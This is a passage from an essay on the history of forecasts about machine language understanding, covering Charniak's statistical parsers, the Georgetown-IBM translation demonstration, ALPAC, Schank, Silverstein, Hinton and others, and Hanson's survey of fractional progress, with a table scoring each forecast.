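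The profile dates his change of approach to about 1990 but also gives his age at the time as 47, which he reached in 1993. Brown University's article dates the change to 1992. In Brown CS's obituary of Charniak, the computer scientist Michael Littman recalls meeting him in 1992 and suggesting that they work together on statistical methods. Charniak replied that he was interested only in probabilistic ones. Presumably he meant that he wanted to reason with probabilities, which a person can supply, rather than estimate them from data. When Littman arrived at Brown a year later, Charniak was using statistical methods, teaching a class on them and writing a textbook. He later divided his career into the statistical period and the one "Before Statistical, or BS".

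Charniak's peers were skeptical. Christopher Riesbeck, who had written a programming textbook with him, heard one of his first talks on the new approach and compared him to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, which gets closer but won't arrive by climbing. Charniak answered, "Well, at least I'll get some bananas!"

### What his parsers achieved

Charniak's successes were mostly better parsers, and by the time he built them he had narrowed his goal a good deal. In his 1981 survey, "parsing" meant going from a sentence to a representation of its meaning, and he doubted that a program could do this without also working out what was going on in the rest of the text. The statistical parsers that made his name only had to produce the sentence's grammatical structure.

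Researchers usually score such a parser by comparing the phrases in its tree with those in a linguist's tree. Precision, P, is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the linguist's phrases that the parser found. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Charniak's parser from 2000 scored 89.7 percent on the standard test, a set of *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank.

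In 2016 he and his student Do Kook Choe improved on this with a neural network. Choe and Charniak, in *Parsing as Language Modeling*, wrote each tree as a single line of symbols. "Dogs chase cats" became

(S (NP dogs )NP (VP chase (NP cats )NP )VP )S

where S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. They then trained a network to predict each symbol from all the earlier ones, just as a language model predicts words. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of the whole line:

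P(z₁, …, zₘ) = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × … × P(zₘ | z₁, …, zₘ₋₁)

A sentence has far too many possible trees for the network to score them all, so the old parser proposed its 50 best candidates, and the program chose the one the network gave the highest probability. Training a network on the treebank's roughly 40,000 sentences took 12 hours on one graphics card.

Choe and Charniak also trained on *New York Times* sentences that no linguist had annotated. They ran two existing parsers on the text and kept 24 million trees on which both agreed.

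| System | Extra *New York Times* trees | F1 on the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Charniak's 2000 parser | no | 89.7% |
| Charniak's 2000 parser | yes | 91.2% |
| Parser plus one network | no | 92.6% |
| Parser plus one network | yes | 93.6% |
| Parser plus eight networks | yes | 93.8% |

The last result was the best anyone had reported on this test. In the obituary, Stefanie Tellex, a colleague at Brown, called it human-level performance and said the work had solved the Penn Treebank. That seems generous. On the sentences that Choe and Charniak used for development, one network without the extra text had an F1 score of 91.7 percent but got the entire tree right for only 40 percent of sentences. Marcus's higher figures for parsers of the 1990s probably come from a more lenient way of scoring whole sentences. When Choe and Charniak added the correct tree to the list of candidates, the network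 still ranked a wrong one higher about half the time. Some of these mismatches may reflect arbitrary choices by the treebank's annotators, but probably not all.

Charniak published a list of sentences that his parser handled badly on his home page at Brown University, to inspire research. His former student Jim Hendler said that people in the field knew him as the man with a counterexample to everybody's theory.

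Even a perfect parser would have helped little with the sprinkler. It would have labeled the subject and verb in both remarks and produced nothing about wet grass. Riesbeck had a point here, since no improvement in F1 would have led to understanding. But the 2016 paper's method turned out to matter much more than its scores. Networks that predict the next symbol, trained with far more text and computing power and without trees, later became the chatbots that can follow conversations like the one about the sprinkler.

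### The brain as a statistical engine

Charniak received the Association for Computational Linguistics' Lifetime Achievement Award in 2011 and used his lecture to describe what he thought a machine would need to learn as a child does. The written version, *The Brain as a Statistical Inference Engine* (2011), contains no timeline, but it gives the clearest technical account of why he might have expected a long wait.

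He started with evidence that people learn language by keeping track of frequencies. In a 1996 experiment, researchers played eight-month-old infants two minutes of invented words such as "biduka" and "pupado", run together without pauses. Afterwards, the infants looked 0.88 seconds longer toward a loudspeaker when it played an unfamiliar combination of syllables than when it played one of the words. They also looked 0.83 seconds longer for combinations they had heard only occasionally, formed by the end of one word and the start of the next. The infants could evidently tell frequent combinations from rare ones.

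If the brain works with probabilities, Charniak argued, it should follow Bayes' law:

P(M | E) ∝ P(M) × P(E | M)

Here M is a possible model of the world and E is the evidence of the senses. The formula means that a model is more credible if it was plausible to begin with and makes the evidence likely. Charniak illustrated the need for both parts with a program that has to divide a stream of speech sounds into words. If the program only makes the evidence as likely as possible, it treats every utterance as one long word and so memorizes its data. Giving it a mild preference for a small vocabulary helps, but it still produces divisions like "youwant to see thebook".

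A child's model also has to be enormous. People can talk about what they see, touch and smell, so Charniak concluded that the model must cover all of these along with language, in effect the entire world as the child knows it. He thought vision was the harder part at the time, and that joint work would help vision researchers more than language researchers.

He then asked how anyone could learn such a model, and found problems with every standard method. Written as a string of speech sounds, "you want to see the book" has 15 symbols, so there are 14 places where a word might end and 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to divide it. One common method has to track all the possibilities, which grow exponentially with length. Another repeatedly goes back over all its data to revise its estimates, so a child using it would have to remember every experience. The usual search method for parsing connects a subject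 to its verb only at the end of the sentence, while people do so much earlier.

This left him with particle filtering, in which a program keeps a small number of guesses and updates them as new evidence comes in. Charniak admitted that it was quite inefficient, but thought that something like it "seems to be the best we can hope for". He was still enthusiastic about the field and said it didn't need to change its focus. A reader could share his enthusiasm and still conclude from his argument that a machine with a child's knowledge of the world was a very long way off.

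### His views at the end of his career

Charniak missed the first years of the neural network revival. Around 2015 or 2016 he realized how far it had taken over his field, and he started reading again, taught a class and wrote a textbook, *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2018). By the time he retired in 2022, he thought that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, must reveal a lot about how the brain works. He called it "the best idea we have for a theory of mind".

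He was much more cautious about AI's effect on society. In the retirement profile, he said AI would transform society "but very gradually, and I think to the better". He didn't expect mass unemployment soon, and thought it might never come. He pointed out that to replace a carpenter, a robot would have to hammer any given nail into any given block of wood, and he didn't think any existing robot could.

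Charniak doesn't seem to have changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. Andy van Dam, who founded Brown's computer science department with Charniak and others, regularly had lunch with him until Charniak died in June 2023. In the obituary, van Dam recalls that Charniak considered recent fears about generative AI largely overblown and thought that artificial general intelligence was nowhere near. His favorite example was bricklaying, which he thought would remain hard for even the most sophisticated robot to do decently.

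However, carpentry and bricklaying are physical skills, so Charniak's doubts about AGI are weak evidence that he still considered language understanding distant in 2023, unless he thought language understanding was AI-complete.

He also admitted to a mistake in the opposite direction. He had expected to see self-driving cars and automatic hospital trolleys by the time he retired, and said he "was completely wrong". So he did not always think machines would take longer than people expected.

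When he died, Charniak was working on a history of AI, part technical account and part memoir. MIT Press published it as *AI & I* (2024), with a foreword by Littman. According to the publisher's description, Charniak argues that classical AI, the tradition he trained in, was almost uniformly unsuccessful, and he favors deep learning for the future.

### Did his experience support a century?

Charniak's reasons for predicting that it would take a century can only be inferred from this record, and they would have changed over time. In 1990 his main evidence was that the sprinkler conversation was still beyond machines 18 years after he finished his doctorate.

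Eighteen years of failure is only weak evidence for a 100-year wait over a 20-year one. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. The chance of going 18 years without one is then 88 percent if the median wait is 100 years and 54 percent if it is 20, so the failures favor the longer wait by a factor of only about 1.6. Someone who had started out thinking a 20-year median three times as likely as a 100-year median should still have thought it more likely in 1990. But the failures are strong evidence against very short waits, since with a median of three years there would have been less than a 2 percent chance of 18 years without success.

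Moreover, nearly all of Charniak's own failures had come from one approach, writing down everyday knowledge by hand. If classical AI was as unsuccessful as he later argued, its record shows that this approach works badly, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it is for a machine to learn the same knowledge from text. He could hardly have predicted the transformer in 1990, but he did know about machine learning, and his years of writing rules by hand had never tested it.

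By 2011 he had a better case. He could list what a learner would need and explain why each familiar method fell short, which is stronger evidence than a run of failures because other researchers can check each step. His inference that "there are not that many options" is the weak point, because neural language models use a method that wasn't on his list. They can use all the earlier words in a text to predict the next one without keeping track of every way of dividing a sentence. The basic training technique was already decades old, but researchers didn't know how much a network would learn about the world if they gave it enough text and computing power, and they couldn't have learned this from Charniak's analysis.

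Charniak's own career was a reason to expect surprises. He changed methods around 1990 and again around 2015. If the field kept replacing its methods every 25 years or so, it would do so about four times in a century, and most of a century-long forecast would be about methods he had never seen. New methods can also get stuck, so a century wasn't necessarily too long, but the forecast should have been very uncertain. He could reasonably have given a century as a median, with a substantial chance of a much earlier arrival. Nothing he had learned about rules or parsers would have justified ruling out the next few decades.

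## The dates that other language researchers gave

Charniak left no dated forecast, but others did, starting in 1954 with forecasts about translation. Their targets ranged from readable English versions of Russian science papers to machines as smart as people. Several of them lived to see their dates pass, and one wrote about why he had changed his mind.

### Translation within five years, 1954

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in more than sixty sentences, and the computer printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Electronic Translation* (1954), a report in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, quotes Léon Dostert, the language scholar who ran the Georgetown side, as predicting that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might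 well be translating between several languages in "important functional areas". He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

Dostert based the date on a plan to start with science, where a word usually has one specialized meaning, and build a separate dictionary for each field. He expected that what the linguists learned there would later help them with everyday language. The demonstration used six rules, and he estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might take a hundred.

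The rules relied on code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. For example, the Russian "gyeneral mayor" should be translated as "major general". The entry for "gyeneral" carried the code 21, and the entry for "mayor" carried 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two translations, so that the stem "ugl-" became "angle" with the ending "-a" and "coal" with "-ya".

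The translations read well mainly because the linguists had prepared the dictionary for them. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the dictionary had only 250 entries, each with at most two English equivalents, which the linguists had picked to suit the chosen sentences. Those sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns if someone had added the words. But the sentences on general topics, which impressed the journalists most, depended on entries written for the occasion. Dostert was extrapolating from examples that left out most of the difficulties.

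Newspapers also reported bolder predictions. According to the *New York Herald Tribune*, the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", choosing the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". It isn't clear whether Dostert said this. In the *New York Times* report that Hutchins (1994) reprinted, IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said a special translating computer should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars believed they could complete the "literary" end of the system by then.

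The five years ran out in January 1959 without any such success. The Georgetown group got no official support until June 1956, and after a few months of work it dropped the 1954 method. But it had systems running at two research centers by 1963, so Dostert could generously be judged only a few years off if rough translations count.

Other translation researchers had dismissed the demonstration from the start. They disliked seeing research announced in newspapers and thought the publicity exaggerated. Hutchins suggests that Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract money, and he succeeded. This is a reason to discount his date, although he seems to have believed in the project. He had been skeptical before the field's first conference in 1952 but came back enthusiastic.

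### ALPAC's refusal to give a date, 1966

In 1964 the US agencies that funded translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. The committee found no machine translation that was useful without human editing, and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of any (ALPAC, 1966).

The report had good evidence about the systems of the time. It prints four systems' translations of the same Russian passage on space biology. One, which was essentially the Georgetown system, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". Editing the output by hand used up any savings. The Air Force was paying about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with editing, compared with $33 for outside translators. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, when the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, editing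 made them slower and more expensive than ordinary translations.

Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed with the committee about the present but was optimistic about the future. He told its chairman he was convinced that fully automatic translation would "some day" be feasible and economical. However, it would take basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would get it. Two years earlier he had written that a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took a similar view in 1963. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Shannon wrote that first-rate translation would need some notion of meaning, which "may take some time and significant innovation". (The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel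 had gone further in 1960 and argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible.)

Yngve refused to give a date because he thought success depended on discoveries, and he had no way to tell when someone would make them. Anyone who accepted this view would have given some probability to early success and some to a very long wait. ALPAC said no one could guarantee that machine translation wouldn't arrive quickly, but it considered a quick arrival very unlikely.

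The committee was right about the near future, since Google Translate was still forty years away. But its report may also have delayed machine translation. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. When sponsors act on a forecast, they can help make it come true, which makes the forecaster's judgment harder to assess.

### Eight years, 500 years and already solved

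In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". This is the best-known short-term forecast of the 1970s, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Since Minsky may never have made the forecast, it would be unfair to count it as one of his failed predictions.

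John McCarthy, another founder of AI, gave a much wider range in 1977. He said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and thought it would take "five to 500 years". That range was too wide to plan around, but it expressed his uncertainty far better than a single date would have.

At the other extreme, some people thought that part of the problem was already solved. In August 1983 Stan Shebs, who worked on applied systems, posted online that his group had "basically solved the language analysis problem". He said their program could find every possible meaning of an ambiguous sentence, limited only by the size of its knowledge base, and that the remaining work was to add the knowledge. Pereira (1983), in *So the language analysis problem has been solved?!?*, replied that he would love to test the solution, and complained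 that much published research on language was impossible to test or reproduce. Shebs had left out choosing among the meanings, which Charniak and others had found hardest.

### Roger Schank's change of mind

Roger Schank, who did more than almost anyone to develop the scripts that early programs used to follow stories, was more willing than most to give dates. At a conference panel in 1984, he recalled a conversation with Charniak from about ten years before. Charniak had kept telling him that he was promising too much and that his goals were very hard. Schank had replied that they were fun and that he thought he could achieve them in ten years.

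"It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, according to the transcript in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He called Charniak a wise man and said he might not be able to do them in fifty years either. He had kept finding new reasons the problems were hard, while fewer and fewer people worked on them because companies were hiring researchers to build products. The anecdote shows that Charniak was already the more cautious of the two in about 1974, long before he changed his methods, but it doesn't indicate that he expected the work to take centuries.

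Schank was more optimistic with reporters. In the 1970s and 1980s, he always told them that machines as smart as people would exist within his lifetime. He was born in 1946, so that meant by roughly the 2020s. In *AI?*, a short essay for a collection on changes of mind, Schank (2008) admits that the answer had seemed safe, "since no one could ever tell me I was wrong".

By 2008 he no longer believed it. He wrote that AI "in the traditional sense" would not happen in his lifetime or in his grandson's. One reason was that he was much older and the field was barely closer. He also argued that people speak, understand and make decisions without knowing how they do it, and that the reasons they give are mostly made up afterwards, so researchers can't copy the process by asking people to describe it. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from specialists, had failed for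 this reason. The systems also became slower as they acquired more rules, whereas human experts get faster as they learn.

He had also made the target harder by saying that a machine like us would need intuitions, its own goals, a personality that nobody had installed, and even dreams. He still expected very capable specialized machines, such as one that knew about every shipping accident and its causes.

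Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, repeated that machines "are not going to think any time soon", this time attacking statistical methods. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. A human player guessed that Eyser was missing an arm. Watson answered "What is a leg?", which was wrong because it didn't say that the leg was missing. In Schank's view, Watson could find the leg in a text but didn't know what was odd about it, and couldn't even have understood the question of why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics. He said that people would not have useful robot servants until robots could understand remarks like "you overcooked that again", which he considered far beyond anything researchers could do.

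In an interview the same year, he gave another reason. Faggella (2015), in *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, quotes him as saying that in the 1980s he hadn't foreseen the "AI winter", the collapse of funding after the hype, and that the money hadn't been there for thirty years. This weakens the case for his pessimism somewhat, because if a lack of money caused the delay, the delay is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, and more money could have shortened it.

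The 2008 argument, like Charniak's failures with hand-written rules, is good evidence that people can't write down what they know, but much weaker evidence that a machine can't learn it from text. His objection to Watson did apply to statistical methods, but it was about only one program. Chatbots can now explain why someone with one leg might compete in the Olympics, although that doesn't show that a robot can look after a home.

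Schank died on January 29, 2023, at the age of 76 (Northwestern Engineering, *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, 2023), two months after the release of ChatGPT. The forecast he had given reporters failed, because machines were not as smart as people in every respect. If he had been talking only about set language tasks, he would have been about right, and his earlier view would have been a better guide than the one he held after thirty more years of disappointment. His forecast about his grandson has not yet been proved right or wrong.

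### Craig Silverstein's 200 to 300 years, 2004

One of the longest forecasts came from Craig Silverstein, who was not a linguist but Google's first employee and its technology director. He liked to say that search engines should be like the computer in *Star Trek*, which understands what people ask it. Battelle (2004), in *Silverstein Hits the Bong, Orlowski Hits the Roof*, reported on a speech that March in which Silverstein imagined "search pets" that would understand emotions, some hundreds of years in the future.

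Silverstein was more exact two months later, in an interview with the technology site CNET that the linguist Mark Liberman quoted on Language Log. He described a computer that people could talk to as they would to a reference librarian. It would know as much as a librarian does about the world and about them, but it wouldn't have to understand emotions. He put this 200 to 300 years away, probably closer to 300. He said that even if it took only 200, he wouldn't be around, and "I will not be able to have anyone gainsay me". Schank had made nearly the same joke about a much shorter forecast.

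Silverstein gave two reasons. Researchers in the 1960s had expected to solve these problems by then, but the field was still "not very much closer" to understanding language. He also considered language "kind of the last frontier" of AI, so he expected it to come after nearly everything else.

The lack of progress, like Charniak's 18 years of failure, was weaker evidence of a long wait than it may have seemed. If the chance of success is the same every year, 40 years without success are only 2.3 times as likely with a median wait of 300 years as with one of 30. Under the same assumption, a forecaster whose median was 300 years should still have given about a 5 percent chance of success by 2026. Silverstein would probably have given a lower chance, since 200 years was the early end of his range.

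Liberman responded with a joke of his own. He recalled a rule for programmers' estimates, which he thought came from the computer scientist Brian Kernighan: double the number and move up to the next unit of time. Half an hour becomes a day, and 200 to 300 years becomes 400 to 600 decades, or four to six thousand years. He added, more seriously, that cultural prediction over millennia, "or even centuries, at this point", seemed absurd to him. He didn't offer a date in place of Silverstein's. His objection applies to any century-scale forecast, including the one attributed to Charniak and confident claims that something won't happen for centuries.

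By 2026 people could ask a chatbot a question in ordinary English, answer its follow-up questions, and have it find and summarize sources. The best models still make mistakes that a good librarian wouldn't, but most of what Silverstein described arrived within about 20 years. His idea of language as the last frontier also held up badly, since chatbots could converse before robots could do housework.

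The journalist John Battelle, who interviewed Silverstein for a book on search, set no date but had a better idea of how it might happen. *How Search Drove Generative AI* (Battelle, 2026) reprints a passage from the book's manuscript, written about 22 years earlier, that contrasts search with Cyc, a project whose staff entered hundreds of thousands of common-sense rules by hand. Battelle expected that approach to keep failing. He thought search would more likely become intelligent through algorithms that exploited what people were already writing and doing on the web, which is fairly close to how language models learned.

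### The hopes of 2014 and 2015

Ten years later, neural networks had made speech and image recognition much more accurate, and some of the people responsible expected language to be next. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said on Reddit in November 2014 that he thought the most exciting areas of the next five years would be "really understanding text and videos". He said he would be disappointed if in five years no program could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". He also expected that within a few years a chip in the ear would translate speech, like the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

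Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, called natural language understanding "the next big step" for deep learning. He meant understanding whole sentences and paragraphs as well as single words, and he didn't say how long the step would take. Christopher Manning dates the remark to June 2015 but cites an article from December 2014. At a workshop in 2015, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened".

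Manning, president of the main professional association for computational linguists in 2015, answered them on the field's behalf. His reply, based on his presidential address, is reprinted in Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017). His advice was "Don't panic." Gains in language had so far been more modest than in speech and vision, where errors had suddenly dropped by 25 or 50 percent. It could easily stay that way, he wrote, because drops that large might be possible only in tasks that deal with raw signals. Most of the improvement in language had come from representing words as lists of numbers, not from deep networks as such.

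He also thought that solving the problems of language would still require people who knew about language. As an example of what they could contribute, he described a project to create one scheme for marking grammar in all languages. He gave no date for machine understanding.

Manning was replying in part to Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher. Jordan had said that with a billion dollars he would build a "NASA-size program" for language processing, but he doubted that the way to do it was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures". Manning was much less doubtful about that approach, and he was right, since it is a fair description of a large language model.

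Hinton's five years ended in November 2019, the same month a neural network reached 90 percent on Winograd schemas. Programs could by then caption short video clips, but they could not give a good account of almost any video until several years later. Language models were no further along, as GPT-2's nonsense about the bear had shown. Hinton was therefore too early, but by only a few years. He had also said only that he would be disappointed, which could mean anything from a 60 to a 95 percent chance.

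LeCun was right about the direction. Lawrence's joke was a more accurate forecast of methods than Manning's reassurance, because general networks trained on plain text soon replaced most of the specialized systems that linguists had helped design. Manning's doubt about dramatic gains was reasonable given the results he had, and he stated it as a possibility. He later dated the big change to 2018, only three years after he wrote.

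### Skeptics before and after ChatGPT

In 2019 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called robust machine reading "still a fairly distant prospect". They gave no date, but *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* makes checkable claims, chiefly that deep learning "is not going to solve this problem". They argued that deep learning had no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, no good way to bring in background knowledge, and no running model of the people and events in a story.

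One of Marcus and Davis's examples was "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer." A reader knows that "she" is the aunt, because the aunt is the one being called. They wrote that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem". The example is half of a Winograd schema, and neural networks could solve most Winograd schemas before the end of that year.

They were not impressed by small improvements, and they gave Google Translate as an example. In August 2018 it translated "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" into French with *fonctionne*, which is used for machines, instead of *travaille*, which is used for people. By March 2019 it got the sentence right, but the mistake came back when they left off the final period or changed "electrician" to "engineer". They concluded that such problems would continue as long as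 the basic algorithm stayed the same.

This part of Marcus and Davis's case has held up better. In 2026 Kelly and colleagues still found leading models that could do a task but failed on a close variant of it. But such failures had become much rarer, and the models that made them could read far better than the two had expected of deep learning.

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who began working on language in the 1970s, was the only one of these skeptics to give a rough length of time. Harvard Magazine's *Language as a litmus test for AI* reports that she expected machines able to take part in everyday human dialogue "probably decades hence". The article is undated, but it was written when Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant were the most advanced systems available. Her examples were mostly about speech: a computer has to recognize from a rising tone that a statement is a question,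 and a speaker may break off to tell the children "Hey, stop that!" She didn't predict which method would succeed, but thought it might have to combine neural networks with rules written by people. Machines have since passed as human in short written chats, well ahead of her estimate. They did much worse than people in the speech test, so her estimate may prove more accurate for spoken conversation.

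In March 2021, Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg called full language understanding a daunting but doable challenge, and also gave no date. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* (2021) describes the design they had in mind. Their system analyzes a remark in up to six stages. After each stage it checks whether its interpretation is good enough to act on, and stops if it is, much as people don't puzzle over every word. The design also includes perception, reasoning and action.

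Nirenburg said that this approach was "absolutely necessary" for machines that reason, learn and communicate reliably at a human level. McShane objected that statistical methods use words in place of their meanings. Chatbots trained to predict words reached the public 20 months later. They are strong evidence that a program can do most language tasks without such a design, but weaker evidence against Nirenburg's claim, because he specified reliability.

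In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky published an essay in the *New York Times* with the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. Fortune (2023) reported that Chomsky thought ChatGPT might be an early step, but that AI equal to human intelligence was still far away. He again gave no date. The essay's main argument was that such programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language", so better test results would not have answered it.

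Language researchers in 2025 and 2026 have argued more about whether the models understand language than about when machines will. Ray Mooney continued to object to the transformer, and other specialists praised the models' command of language, but none of them gave a forecast when doing so. The date has already passed for anyone who thinks the models understand language. If they are instead the wrong kind of system, as others think, it depends on an invention that nobody has described.

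### What became of the forecasts

In the table, "none" includes phrases such as "far away", which no event could contradict. Outcomes are as of December 2026.

| Speaker and year | Target | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Translation in important fields, several languages | 1957 to 1959 | Missed; rough translations in use by 1963 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Useful translation without human editing | None | Right about the near future; in wide use from 2006 |
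| Yngve, 1966 | Fully automatic, economical translation | None ("anybody's guess") | Achieved for many everyday purposes |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Breakthroughs needed for AI | 1982 to 2477 | Too wide to miss easily |
| Schank, about 1974 | His own research goals | About 1984 | Missed, as he admitted |
| Schank, 1970s and 1980s | Machines as smart as people | Within his lifetime | Missed; he died in January 2023 |
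| Schank, 2008 | Machines that are like people | After his grandson's lifetime | Open |
| Silverstein, 2004 | A computer like a reference librarian | 2204 to 2304 | Mostly achieved by 2026 |
| Liberman, 2004 | The same | None; thought century-scale prediction absurd | Nothing to score |
| Hinton, 2014 | A program that watches a video and tells the story | November 2019 | Partly achieved by then, fully some years later |
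| LeCun, 2014 or 2015 | Understanding sentences and paragraphs | None ("next big step") | Right about the direction |
| Manning, 2015 | Dramatic gains in language from deep learning | None; thought they might not come | They came from 2018 |
| Marcus and Davis, 2019 | Reliable reading of simple texts | None ("fairly distant") | Mostly achieved, by deep learning |
| Grosz, before ChatGPT | Everyday human dialogue | "Probably decades" | Achieved in short written chats, not in the speech test |
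| McShane and Nirenburg, 2021 | Full language understanding | None ("doable") | Depends on the meaning of "full" |
| Chomsky, 2023 | AI equal to human intelligence | None ("far away") | Open |

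## How a rate of progress becomes a century

Schank and Silverstein both argued from how little progress they had seen, but neither tried to measure it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he began in 2012 and updated until 2017, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to turn such impressions into a date. An expert estimates how much of the way to human level a field has covered in the past 20 years, called its fractional progress, and a simple division gives the time remaining. For language, the answers imply a wait of roughly one or two centuries.

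### Hanson's survey

Hanson researched AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI, and began to wonder how far the field had come since the early 1990s. He was most impressed by a program that described simple videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true and only 7.9 percent relevant to the main event, which Hanson thought was good for such a hard problem. He guessed that the areas he knew best had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

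Over the next five years he put the question to about fifteen experts, mostly people he met at talks and workshops. He wanted them to judge each field as researchers had conceived of it 20 years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define a field by the parts that went well. The table gives most of the answers.

| Respondent and year | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
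| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | not reported |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | faster in the last five years |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | none |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | none |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early stages of human vision | 5% | slower |
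| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | faster in the last five years |
| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not reported |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not reported |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | past human level 20 years before | not reported |

Cardie, a Cornell computer scientist, gave the highest figure for any field that had not already reached human level. A few months earlier, the Cornell Daily Sun's *Prof. Claire Cardie Investigates Online Speech Patterns* (2013) had described her field's ultimate goal as producing language as well as a human does.

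Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that he agreed with Cardie, but he gave no percentage of his own. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, that deeper question answering still had far to go, and that search engines already far surpassed people at finding a relevant page. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tabulated the answers, lists Norvig as agreeing with Cardie but notes that his reply is hard to fit into the framework. It is hard to see how a single percentage could cover both an ability already past human level and one that still had far to go.

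### From 20 percent to a date

Suppose a field has covered a share f of the distance in T years. If f is a share of the whole distance, from where the field stood 20 years ago to human level, then at a constant rate the whole journey takes T/f years, and T of them have passed:

years left = T/f − T

For Cardie's answer, this gives 20/0.2 − 20 = 80 years, so language would reach human level in 2093. But Hanson also described his question as comparing how far a field had come with how far it still had to go. If Cardie meant that the progress so far equaled 20 percent of the distance left, the remaining time is T/f, or 100 years, and the date is 2113. Hanson's phrase "relative to the starting point" fits the 80-year reading better. The 100-year reading matches the forecast attributed to Charniak, but nothing suggests that he reached it this way.

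Twenty years matter much less than the assumption that the rate stays constant. Suppose instead that the yearly rate doubles every decade. If the field covered 6.7 percent of the whole distance in the first decade, it covered 13.3 percent in the second, which makes Cardie's 20 percent. It would then cover 26.7 percent in the third decade and 53.3 percent in the fourth, and that completes the journey. Only 20 years remain, not 80. In general, if the rate doubles every D years,

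years left = D × log₂(1 + (2^(T/D) − 1)/f) − T

With D = 10, T = 20 and f = 0.2, the logarithm is log₂ 16 = 4, so the result is 40 − 20 = 20. The next table applies both formulas to other answers, treating each answer as a share of the whole distance.

| Progress in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
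| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |

At a constant rate of progress, an estimate of 1 percent implies a wait about 25 times as long as an estimate of 20 percent. If progress keeps doubling, the wait is only about three times as long. Knowing whether progress is accelerating would therefore be more useful for predicting the date than knowing the exact percentage.

Hanson concluded that, if the pace didn't change, AI as a whole would probably need another hundred years or more to reach human level, and possibly "a great many centuries". To draw that conclusion from the percentages, he also had to assume that experts can measure the distance to human level, that progress comes in many small steps, and that human-level AI can't arrive until most subfields have reached that level.

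### Measuring the distance

Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed possible reasons why Hanson's answers implied much longer waits than researchers gave when asked directly for a date. One was that estimating the distance is hopelessly difficult, so that the percentages mean nothing. (She allowed that the same might be true of the dates.)

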